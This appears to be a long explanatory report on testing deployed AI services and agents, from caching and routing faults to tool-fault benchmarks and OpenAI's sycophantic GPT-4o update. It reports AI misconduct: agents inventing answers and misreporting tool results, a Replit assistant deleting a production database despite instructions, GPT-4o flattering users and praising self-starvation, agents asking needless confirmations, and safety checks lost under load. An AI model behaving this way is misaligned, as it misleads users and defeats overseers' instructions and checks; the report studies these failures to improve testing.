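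If the 3% was a fall from 80% to 77%, detecting it takes about 2,900 items per version by the formula above. An evaluation with 500 coding tasks would have detected it only about one time in five. Comparing the two versions task by task can reduce the number needed. When many evaluations are run, some will show a drop by chance even if quality hasn't changed. Chance is a less likely explanation here because two models had the same result.

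| Change | In service (2026) | Checks before release | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium effort by default | 4 March to 7 April | Internal evaluations, which showed a small loss | Complaints from users |
| Reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification, use by staff | Reports from users, then more than a week of investigation |
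| Length limit | 16 to 20 April | Weeks of internal testing and a set of evaluations | A broader evaluation during the investigation |

Many Anthropic staff used a version of Claude Code for trying out new features instead of the public one. An internal experiment with message queues made the caching fault harder to reproduce, and a change in how the program displays reasoning suppressed it in most sessions, even when engineers tried the public version. The fault also appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and few test scripts wait that long. A test could instead set the program's clock forward by an hour, send three messages and count the blocks of reasoning in each request. Checking what the software sends is much easier than judging whether a model has become forgetful.

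Users again provided the decisive evidence, and Anthropic credits those who sent reports through the product's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online. General complaints that Claude had got worse were less useful because the three changes overlapped and affected different people at different times.

### Anthropic's remedies

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic developed evaluations that distinguish working servers from broken ones more reliably. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and to develop better tools for investigating users' reports while protecting their privacy. These measures suit the routing fault well, provided that the evaluations cover each group of servers. The evaluations would not have caught the 2026 caching fault unless someone had also run them through Claude Code, with an idle hour in the middle.

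Anthropic's April 2026 remedies cover the product as well as the servers. More staff will use the exact public version. Every change to Claude Code's system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and engineers will keep testing the effect of individual lines. Anthropic will add a waiting period and a gradual rollout for any change that might make the model less capable. But the canary group that gets a change first is a small sample, and measuring its average accuracy will not reveal a drop of 0.16 points within a few hours.

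Anthropic also gave the faulty caching code to its automated reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the error when it had access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. The result is promising, but the test covered a single known error and did not measure how many false alarms such a reviewer would raise in daily use.

Customers can monitor a service by repeating the same test. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, regularly sends 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless, to models from ten developers. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows mostly steady scores between 6 October and 5 November, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. The scores alone cannot show whether Anthropic had deliberately relaxed a filter. Either way, a laboratory that rejected the model as too cautious after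 testing it in October would have been relying on an outdated result by November.

### One open model, many providers

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can run the model and sell access to it. Buyers tend to assume the model is the same everywhere. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open Kimi models, built the K2 Vendor Verifier to test this. The tool sends a fixed set of prompts to a provider and compares the model's tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. A tool call is a structured request from the model to another program, such as a search engine.

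vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when an engineer ran this test on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. From about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's service produced 1,286 valid tool calls and no invalid ones. The same model on vLLM produced 218 valid calls. The engineer found three faults, all of them in how the software prepared the model's input or read its output:

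- vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model continued the text instead of replying. For security, vLLM passed on only those settings that a model's formatting code explicitly declared, and Kimi's code had not declared this one.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the formatting code copied the list into the prompt, brackets and all.
- vLLM discarded tool calls whose labels did not exactly follow Moonshot's format. The model sometimes imitated irregular labels from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service corrects those before the model receives them, but vLLM did not.

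The first two closely resemble training-serving skew, because the model received text in a format it had not been trained on. After Moonshot corrected the model's formatting code, the engineer repeated the test, and the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the article gives both 971 and 1,007). More than 300 calls were still invalid, some because the model called a tool that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component that allows only the offered tools, so some of the reliability that buyers credited to the model came from the software around it.

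Moonshot has since released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that users or providers had often caused odd benchmark scores by choosing the wrong sampling settings, but that differences between Moonshot's own service and others were also widespread for other reasons. The new test first checks that a provider enforces the right settings. It then looks for gross faults with a five-minute test of reading text in pictures, and a second picture test checks how the provider prepares images. Contest mathematics problems with very long answers expose errors that build up over thousands of tokens. The last two tests cover tool calls and complete programming tasks.

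The full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot plans to publish every provider's results, and it lets providers test new models before release. Moonshot competes with these providers and uses its own service as the standard for the comparison. But a provider can check the verdict by running most of the tests itself, though the programming test is not public.

Providers also have commercial reasons to change how a model runs. Many save memory by storing the KV cache at lower numerical precision. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* finds that this can weaken a model's safety behaviour, in ways that differ between models. Its audit identifies the type of failure with 20 prompts, in about 35 minutes on one GPU. Repairs matched to the type of failure recovered up to 97% of the lost safety behaviour and used at most 7% more memory.

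Speed tests can miss such faults. Large services often use one group of machines to read the prompt and another to write the answer, so they have to copy the cache between them. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact* describes a fault in SGLang, another open-source program for serving models, that put parts of the cache in the wrong places. In a test that asked for 128 facts hidden in a text of 127,500 tokens, the system found 2 before the repair and all 128 after it. A benchmark that measured only tokens per second would have given the broken version a good score.

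### Answers that depend on how busy the server is

A server without faults may still answer the same question differently from one minute to the next. This can happen even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token and the answers should be identical. In 2025 the US AI company Thinking Machines asked an open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers, according to its *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and the texts diverged further after that.

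The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1,230 + 4 = 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two fours first, 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. The order of addition changes the result, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks.

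Thinking Machines found that the answers differed mainly because the software adds numbers in a different order for batches of different sizes, and the size depends on how many other people are using the server. Many engineers had blamed the chips, which do thousands of calculations at once and may finish them in any order, but the usual operations give identical results every time they run on the same batch. When the researchers rewrote the operations so that the order no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the rewritten operations took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, compared with 26 seconds for the usual ones.

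Batch size can also affect whether a model refuses a dangerous request. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* retested 55 cases in which a verdict had seemed to flip with batch size. On standard vLLM, 22 of them (40%) flipped again, and none did with batch-independent operations. Because the cases were chosen for having seemed to flip before, the 40% rate does not measure how common flips are in general. Across 15 models, flips were about as frequent on ordinary tasks as on safety prompts, so batch size did not seem to weaken refusals in particular. The paper recommends testing refusals at the batch setting the service uses.

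Faults like the misrouting of August 2025 would be far easier to find if a healthy system always returned the same text for the same prompt. A tester could then compare answers character by character instead of scoring them. With 0.8% of requests going to the wrong server, and assuming that those servers word their answers differently, about 375 requests would give a 95% chance of catching a misrouted one, whereas the accuracy test needed nearly a million questions per version. However, harmless updates and moves from one kind of chip to another also change the wording, so engineers would still have to find out whether a change had made the answers worse.

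### Safety checks under load

Some services use a second program to check prompts and answers for harmful content while the main model is running. If the server runs short of memory, these checks may fail while users still get answers. AI in Testing Daily's *Where Live AI Apps Break* (2026) summarises a load test from Project Iris, run jointly by the SGLang team and the AI company Reflection AI. When 64 people or programs used the server at once and it cleared memory by its standard method, the system dropped 18.38% of the safety checks. When the engineers protected the memory that the checks needed, the server produced 59.95 million tokens over six hours without dropping any checks.

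A conversation usually needs several checks, which makes it more likely that at least one is missed. If each check had an independent 18.38% chance of being dropped, about 64% of conversations with five checks would miss at least one (1 − 0.8162^5). The six-hour run without a miss is fairly strong evidence that the repair works under that load. If each answer in the run had 1,000 tokens and one check, there were about 60,000 checks, and the 3/n rule gives a 95% confidence bound on the miss rate of one in 20,000.

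As with Waymo's cars in the blackout, a test with a single user could easily have found nothing wrong. Engineers therefore have to run the safety checks and the main model together, at the highest load they expect. They also have to decide what the service does when a check doesn't finish. It can hold back the answer, which annoys users on a busy day, or send it unchecked. A tester can find out which it does by fault injection, which here means making the checking program time out on purpose and seeing whether the answer still reaches the user.

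## Language model agents given faulty tools and reworded requests

A language model agent depends on much more software than a model that only writes text. An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model picks an action, such as a database query, other software carries it out, and the model uses the result to pick the next action until it judges the task finished. Engineers call the code that runs this loop a scaffold, and the programs the model can call are its tools. Tools can time out, return old data or change their format, and users phrase the same request in many ways.

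### Succeeding every time

Agent benchmarks usually report the share of tasks an agent completes in a single run. That figure does not show whether the agent would complete the same task again, because model outputs vary between runs and one different step can change all the later ones.

Researchers measure repeatability with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task. The measure comes from τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. As Aayush Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, notes, if the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

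pass^k = p^k.

An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs has a 0.9^8 = 43% chance of succeeding in all of eight runs, which is its pass^8. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, which for this agent over eight runs is almost 100%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run an agent eight times and keep the version that works, but pass^k is more relevant to an airline whose customers each get one attempt.

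Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly on pass^k. Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while another always completes nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth. Over eight runs, the average pass^k is 43% for the first agent and 90% for the second. The second agent's owner can find the task it fails and give it to a person, but this doesn't work for the first agent because it could fail on any task.

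### Fifteen models under three kinds of change

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and code. From τ-bench, they used 26 tasks in which the agent handles airline bookings and left out 24 others because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

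They ran each task five times without changes, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Then they altered the conditions in three ways:

- **Faults:** each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a fault, usually a timeout, a server error, a lost connection or a refusal because of too many requests.
- **Formats:** tools returned "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00", for example, or renamed the field "flight_number" to "flightNumber".
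- **Wording:** GPT-4o rewrote each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.

To measure how repeatable the unaltered runs were, they calculated

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²,

where p̂ is the share of a task's five runs that succeeded. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p̂(1 − p̂), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p̂ − 1)².

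| Successes in five runs | Consistency |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

Using only five runs makes agents look slightly more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run should score 0 but would average 0.2.

Robustness to faults is a ratio:

fault robustness = min(accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, 1).

An agent that completes 80% of tasks normally and 76% with faults scores 0.95, the second rate divided by the first. The researchers used the same ratio for altered formats and wording.

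Most models scored close to 1 for fault robustness on τ-bench and nearly as high on GAIA, and altered formats also did little harm. Rewording the requests caused more problems. Most of the leading models handled it well on τ-bench, but several became much less accurate on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline agent has few actions to choose from, so a slight misreading often still leads to the right one. On the open web, the same misreading can start a different search, and later steps build on that search.

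Some of the loss may come from flaws in the rewritten requests. In one published example, the original request is for a city's population in "the most recent census data available", but a rewrite says only "recent census data", which an older census would satisfy. The only quality filter the paper describes removed very short rewrites. Faulty rewording also caused false alarms in Terragni's metamorphic tests, so testers should read a sample of the rewrites before attributing the loss to the agent.

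In Gupta's earlier experiments with older models, wording also affected how often agents succeeded. Agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original requests and in 88.1% when the requests also contained paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections.

### Reliability rose less than accuracy

Over the two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both of the Princeton team's benchmarks. Overall reliability, which averages consistency, robustness and how well an agent predicts its own success, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

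The consistency formula may explain part of this lag. An agent that always fails a task gets the top consistency score for it. If a better model succeeds in three runs out of five, accuracy on that task rises from 0 to 60%, but consistency drops from 1 to 0.04. Low consistency can therefore be a step towards doing a task well. It is still a fair warning to users, because they can't tell which attempt will work.

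Rabanser and colleagues address the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They agree that this is true of a model that never fails, but think current models are far from that point.

Another way to cope with failures is to have people check the doubtful cases, but this only works if the agent can tell which cases those are. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was. Recent models were better than earlier ones at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

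The researchers left safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the rest of the time would still have a good average. They cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

### Faults taken from bug reports

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* that faults did far more harm. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The researchers collected 57,240 discussions of problems and proposed changes from 1,774 public MCP projects. A language model sorted them by type of failure and how long it lasted, and two researchers checked 117 of its decisions. About 14,800 discussions described a failure. The researchers then built a program that sits between an agent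 and its tools and injects faults in the proportions found in those discussions.

The experiment used two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, with three scaffolds. Each combination of model and scaffold attempted 25 tasks three times under each of three conditions: without the injector, with an injector that changed nothing, and with an injector that introduced faults. This gave 1,350 runs in total. Another language model graded the results from 0 to 10.

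Faults reduced the average score for task completion from 8.08 to 3.23. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its normal score than the smaller one. It also finished fewer runs, 91.1% against 95.6%, mostly because it ran out of time. The data do not rule out a modest effect of size in either direction, and two models from one family are weak evidence about size in general. Agents using the LangChain scaffold seemed to keep more of their normal score than agents using the other two scaffolds, but the evidence for this is also weak.

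### Why the results differ so much

An agent in the MCP study kept 40% of its normal score on average, while most agents tested at Princeton kept nearly all of theirs. Much of the difference probably comes from how many faults the agents encountered and how long those faults lasted.

At Princeton, a fault rarely reached the agent. According to the paper's pseudocode, when the injector triggered a fault, it first retried the call up to three times itself, with chances of 30%, 50% and 70% that the call would go through. The agent saw a fault only if all three attempts failed, so the share of calls that returned one was

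0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%.

In a task with ten tool calls, an agent would have only a 19% chance of seeing any fault (1 − 0.979^10). If it did see one, its next call would almost certainly work.

In the MCP study, permanent faults made up 91% of the fault mix. The injector usually picked one fault at the first tool call and applied it to every later call, whichever tool the agent tried. Of the 450 runs in the fault condition, 395 had at least one fault and averaged 2.72 points. The other 55 averaged 6.93 points, and some of these had no faults because the agent never called a tool.

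A rough calculation shows how much exposure alone could matter. If only 19% of runs had met a fault and those had still averaged 2.72, while the rest kept the normal 8.08, the overall average would have been

0.19 × 2.72 + 0.81 × 8.08 = 7.06,

or 87% of the normal score. Faults that disappear on the next call would do less harm than permanent ones and bring the figure closer to Princeton's.

The choice of models probably explains less of the gap. The Princeton team also tested older and smaller models, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and most of its 15 models scored near the maximum. The scoring methods differ too, but not in a way that clearly accounts for it. In the MCP study, an agent that honestly reported a broken map tool and offered another approach scored 0, but it would also have failed the Princeton benchmarks, which check the final answer or database. The MCP grader could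 also be generous. A run that did its unit conversions from memory, without calling a tool, got 9.8 points for fulfilling the task.

Lasting faults are overrepresented in bug reports. A tool with a wrong web address fails on every call, so a user can reproduce the problem and report it. A tool that loses one call in 1,000 to a network glitch usually works on the next attempt, so hardly anyone reports it, even if such glitches cause more failed calls over a year. The researchers also counted discussions, not failed calls. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and call their mix a stress profile. They point out that 61% of 520 software faults in NASA missions were also reproducible, but that figure is also a count of defects, not of how often they caused trouble.

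Neither result therefore predicts how a particular company's agent will perform. A company can get a closer estimate by testing its agent with faults that match the frequency and duration of those in its own tool logs. A separate test with a tool that stays broken would show whether the agent stops, finds another way to do the task or invents an answer.

### Lasting faults with another way round

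A test that contains both passing and lasting faults allows a more direct comparison. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. Each task had an alternative route to the answer. The researchers injected nine types of fault in 2,100 runs and sorted the results into correct answers, made-up answers and honest failures. The table shows six of the faults, averaged over the four agents:

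| Fault | Does a retry help? | Correct | Made up | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Locked database | Half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| File or record not found | Never | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Login required | Never | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | Never | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Incomplete data | Never | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |

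Agents recovered from a missing file about as often as from a timeout, although no retry could bring the file back. So a lasting fault need not be fatal if the agent can find another way. Agents in the MCP study usually had no other way, because the fault affected all their tools. (Each fault fits only some of the 30 tasks, so the rows do not cover exactly the same work.)

DeepSeek-V4 gave the correct answer in 68% of faulted runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 63%, compared with 33% for Llama-3.1-70B and 19% for Llama-3.1-8B. These results are consistent with the MCP study's finding about size, because that study compared each model with its own normal score. The larger Llama may simply be better at the tasks.

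### Wrong data in the right format

Incomplete data produced by far the most made-up answers. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. Nothing had crashed, so the agent received no error message. In 91% of runs where a tool returned partial or garbled data, the agent repeated the call at most once.

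Agents showed the same weakness in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), where they treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents in 120 scenarios. Every agent did worst with data that were out of date, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure. Three of the five agents presented it as current, although the tool's response included the year.

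AgentCheck also lets developers test a repair. It records every tool response in a normal run, then repeats the run with one response changed. After the developer adds a safeguard, AgentCheck injects the same fault again. Retrying failed calls raised the weakest agent's success with timeouts from three scenarios in ten to all ten. With out-of-date data, the agent succeeded in three or four scenarios in ten whatever the safeguard, since a second request returns the same old figure.

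Kaynar and colleagues tried a stronger safeguard, a monitor that combines a second language model with ordinary code. The code checks whether the figures in an answer appear in any tool's output and recalculates totals. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and made-up ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. But recalculating the 32,000 dollar total would not have exposed the missing half, because the total was correct for the rows the tool had returned. A developer could catch that fault by having the tool report how many rows the full table contains.

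Telling the agent what went wrong can also help. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes ToolMaze, a benchmark in which failures are visible or hidden, and temporary or permanent. When software attached a note to a faulty result naming the problem and the tools that could help, success across four models rose from 10.9% to 28.1%.

### Newer models and advice that backfires

Some recent models handle simple recoverable faults so well that the tests no longer distinguish between them. In *AgentFaultBench*, Sachin Gupta (2026) had agents read files, create an issue and write a report in GitLab, a system for managing software projects. Gupta injected faults such as rate limits, server errors and lost responses, then checked the resulting files and issues. In later experiments, with automatic recovery built into the software around the model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed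 every recoverable case for which there was a result, but GPT-4o mini, from 2024, did not.

The prompt supplied the exact text of the issue and the report, so the agents only had to carry out the steps. The result therefore does not show that they would notice a wrong figure in a spreadsheet.

The study mainly tested whether advice helps an agent recover. When an agent tried to finish too early, it received either a neutral reminder to take another turn or advice that listed the unfinished steps and gave instructions. GPT-4o mini completed 65.7% of runs with the neutral reminder and 57.4% with the advice. In all 20 cases where only the neutral reminder led to success, the agent had hit a rate limit that would have passed within seconds. After receiving the advice in these cases, the agent called no more tools and reported that the task was incomplete.

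The advice ended with an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a required step remained blocked. That instruction may have encouraged the agent to give up, though the experiment could not separate its effect from that of the rest of the advice. GPT-6.1 Sol also did worse with the advice than with the neutral reminder in an earlier experiment. In 17 of 215 pairs of runs, it succeeded only with the reminder, and in none did it succeed only with the advice. A developer who had compared the advice with no message might have credited it with a benefit that came from the extra turn.

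### When a failed run counts as evidence

Even when an agent clearly fails after an injected fault, the fault may not be the cause, because agents vary so much from run to run. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, two runs of the same task without faults ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. With timeouts or corrupted data, the figure stayed within normal variation. Only removing a tool clearly lowered it, to 39.9%. Testers therefore need repeated runs without faults for comparison.

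In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) also ask whether the agent could have known that the tool was wrong. They injected faults into τ-bench's shop and airline tasks and tested two DeepSeek models, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Before injecting a fault, they made sure the model could solve the task without it. They completed 1,191 runs with faults.

In one type of fault, the agent changes a flight and the airline's system replies "success" but leaves the booking as it was. An agent that tells the customer the flight has changed has relied on false information. Whether it ignored evidence depends on the order of events. It may have looked up the unchanged booking before telling the customer, only afterwards, or never. If T_E is the step at which the contrary evidence appears and T_S is the step at which the agent first uses the affected information, then a claim that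 the agent disregarded the evidence requires

T_E < T_S.

The main analysis of this fault covers 141 runs. In 101 of them, the agent relied on the false confirmation:

| When the agent saw the unchanged booking | Runs |
|---|---|
| Before first using the false confirmation | 17 |
| After using it | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

The agents were wrong in 72% of runs, but they had already seen evidence against the false confirmation in only 12%. In the other failures, they hadn't checked. A developer can fix that by making the software look up every booking after a change, but this would not help an agent that sees the unchanged booking and still reports success.

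The outcome also depended on a small detail of the test, a cue that encouraged agents to look up the booking again. When the researchers removed it, the number of agents that looked again fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and the number that relied on the false confirmation rose from 76 to all 115. A benchmark that included such a cue would make the same agents look much more careful.

The strongest evidence of carelessness comes from another fault, in which the researchers moved the date of a return flight to before the outbound flight and left the outbound date correct. The agents could have noticed the error without an extra lookup, because both dates were in the same tool response, but they used the impossible date in all 149 runs that the researchers could assess.

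Of the 27 agents that saw the unchanged booking too late, 26 had stopped endorsing the false confirmation by the end. A test that checked only the final message would not have detected that they had first misinformed the customer.

### Actions that happen twice

A failure in the middle of an action can leave an agent unable to tell whether the action was completed. Suppose an agent asks a support system to create a ticket, and the connection breaks before a reply arrives. The agent's record looks the same whether or not the system created the ticket, so trying again could create a duplicate, while assuming success could leave the customer without a ticket.

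Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested several designs for the software that carries out an agent's actions. The experiment used 96 recorded model responses instead of live agents, so every design received the same requests. Xu interrupted the actions at chosen points and used the target system's own records to count the actions that had taken place. Each of three simpler designs carried out an action more than once in 117 of 200 comparisons involving a crash or a repeated request, while the full design did so in none.

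The full design records each action before sending it and gives it a fixed identifier. The target system uses the identifier to avoid performing the same action twice, which engineers call idempotency. After a crash, the software checks with the target system whether the action took place, a step called reconciliation.

Preventing duplicates was not enough for recovery. Without reconciliation, no action happened twice, but in all 100 cases where the software had crashed just after an action, it could not determine whether the action had taken place. An agent therefore could not truthfully tell a customer whether the ticket existed.

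When Xu delayed or dropped the target system's reply, the simpler designs repeated every new alert and every ticket update. But they never repeated a change that the system accepts only from a particular starting state, such as moving a case from "open" to "closed". The case was already closed when the repeated request arrived, so the system rejected it.

In these tests, the protection slowed the full design to about one seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. The full design also did not mark an action as complete without a saved record of it, so when Xu made record saving fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. A bank might accept that to avoid unrecorded payments, but a service that sends reminders might not.

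The 200 comparisons reused 24 invented cases, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. The simpler designs also had no protection against repeated requests. The exact rates would differ elsewhere, but any team can run the test before release by cutting the connection just after the target system has acted, letting the agent continue, and counting the tickets.

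## OpenAI's GPT-4o update and tests built from real conversations

Researchers who test agents have to invent faults or collect them from bug reports. A company with millions of users can also test models on those users' past conversations. OpenAI now replays old ChatGPT conversations with a new model to predict how it will behave after release. OpenAI's earlier tests missed problems in a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew in April 2025.

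OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of what went wrong. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them even when that could do harm. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that it fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about someone who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations in praise of hunger and dizziness, which it wrote.

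By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see that the model was not behaving as they had expected. They changed its system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### How the model learned to flatter

In the last stage of training, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer.

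The update also included changes to memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. As with Waymo's school buses, testing the changes separately could not show their combined effect.

### What the release tests showed

OpenAI had four kinds of evidence before the release:

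| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testers | Long conversations with staff who know the company's principles for model behaviour | Some found that the model "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm that a malicious user could do, and answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
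| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Those users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written principles explicitly discourage it and its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not made that research part of the release process. The expert testers did not name sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style.

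OpenAI had to decide whether to release the GPT-4o update when its scores were good but a few people were uneasy about it. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test deserved less weight than it got. What matters is how differently sound and faulty updates would perform on a test:

odds of a fault afterwards = odds before × P(result if faulty) / P(result if sound).

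Suppose one update in ten makes the model too flattering, so the odds that a given update does so are 1 to 9. Suppose also that expert testers feel uneasy about 40% of the flattering updates and 10% of the sound ones. If they feel uneasy about an update, the odds that it is too flattering rise to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. If flattering updates win 90% of A/B tests because people enjoy flattery, and sound ones win 60%, then a win multiplies the odds by another 1.5 and raises the probability to 40%. With these invented numbers, the good A/B result is slight evidence that the update is too flattering, and adding more users to the test would only measure the same preference more precisely.

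OpenAI also used the thumbs ratings both as a reward in training and as a measure in the A/B test. A model that had learned to get thumbs-ups would naturally do well on that measure. The test was too short to show whether people were still glad of the answers months later. In its first account, OpenAI admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

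### New acceptance criteria

After the rollback, OpenAI began treating problems with hallucination (made-up facts), deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, as it already did with some safety risks. It committed to blocking a model based on testers' impressions or rough proxy measurements, even when the A/B test looks good. It also promised to test for sycophancy and, in some cases, to add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch.

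These criteria would have given the uneasy testers more influence in April. But OpenAI set no threshold for how many doubts, or how serious, should stop a release, so much still depends on judgement. Feedback from volunteers may not settle whether to release a model either, since people who ask to try new models could enjoy flattery as much as the users in the A/B test did.

### Replaying old conversations

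A new sycophancy test covers a fault that OpenAI already knows about. To look for unknown faults in ordinary use, the company's researchers developed a method they call deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works:

1. Software removes account identifiers and other identifying information from recent conversations.
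2. The researchers pick user messages at random. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
3. The new model writes the next answer.
4. An automated audit searches the answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
5. A second model, with fixed instructions, grades each answer for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of bad answers is the forecast.
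6. After the release, the same grader checks real answers, and the researchers compare the two rates.

For example, if someone asked GPT-5.2 about a rash in January, GPT-5.4 would receive the same conversation, up to and including the question, and write its own reply. As in a shadow run, no user sees that reply. But the inputs are stored instead of live, so the researchers can give the same ones to several models.

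The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues measured error by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller, so a perfect forecast scores 1. The median error was 1.5. If the actual rate was 10 in 100,000, a forecast with the median error would have been 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

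The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and their quality varied widely. The table gives six of them, as rates per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
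| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple. Its worst prediction, which was off by a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something.

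The two behaviours in the table that most resemble the GPT-4o problem are encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusions. The replay predicted a slight fall in both, but both rose. None of the 20 categories was flattery itself. So the study gives little reason to think that a replay would have predicted how sycophantic the April 2025 update was, unless OpenAI had added a grader for sycophancy or the audit had found the problem.

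The replay method did better than OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the usual test did so in seven. Three of the usual test's six failures concerned extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to the test prompts, so the test could not predict a change.

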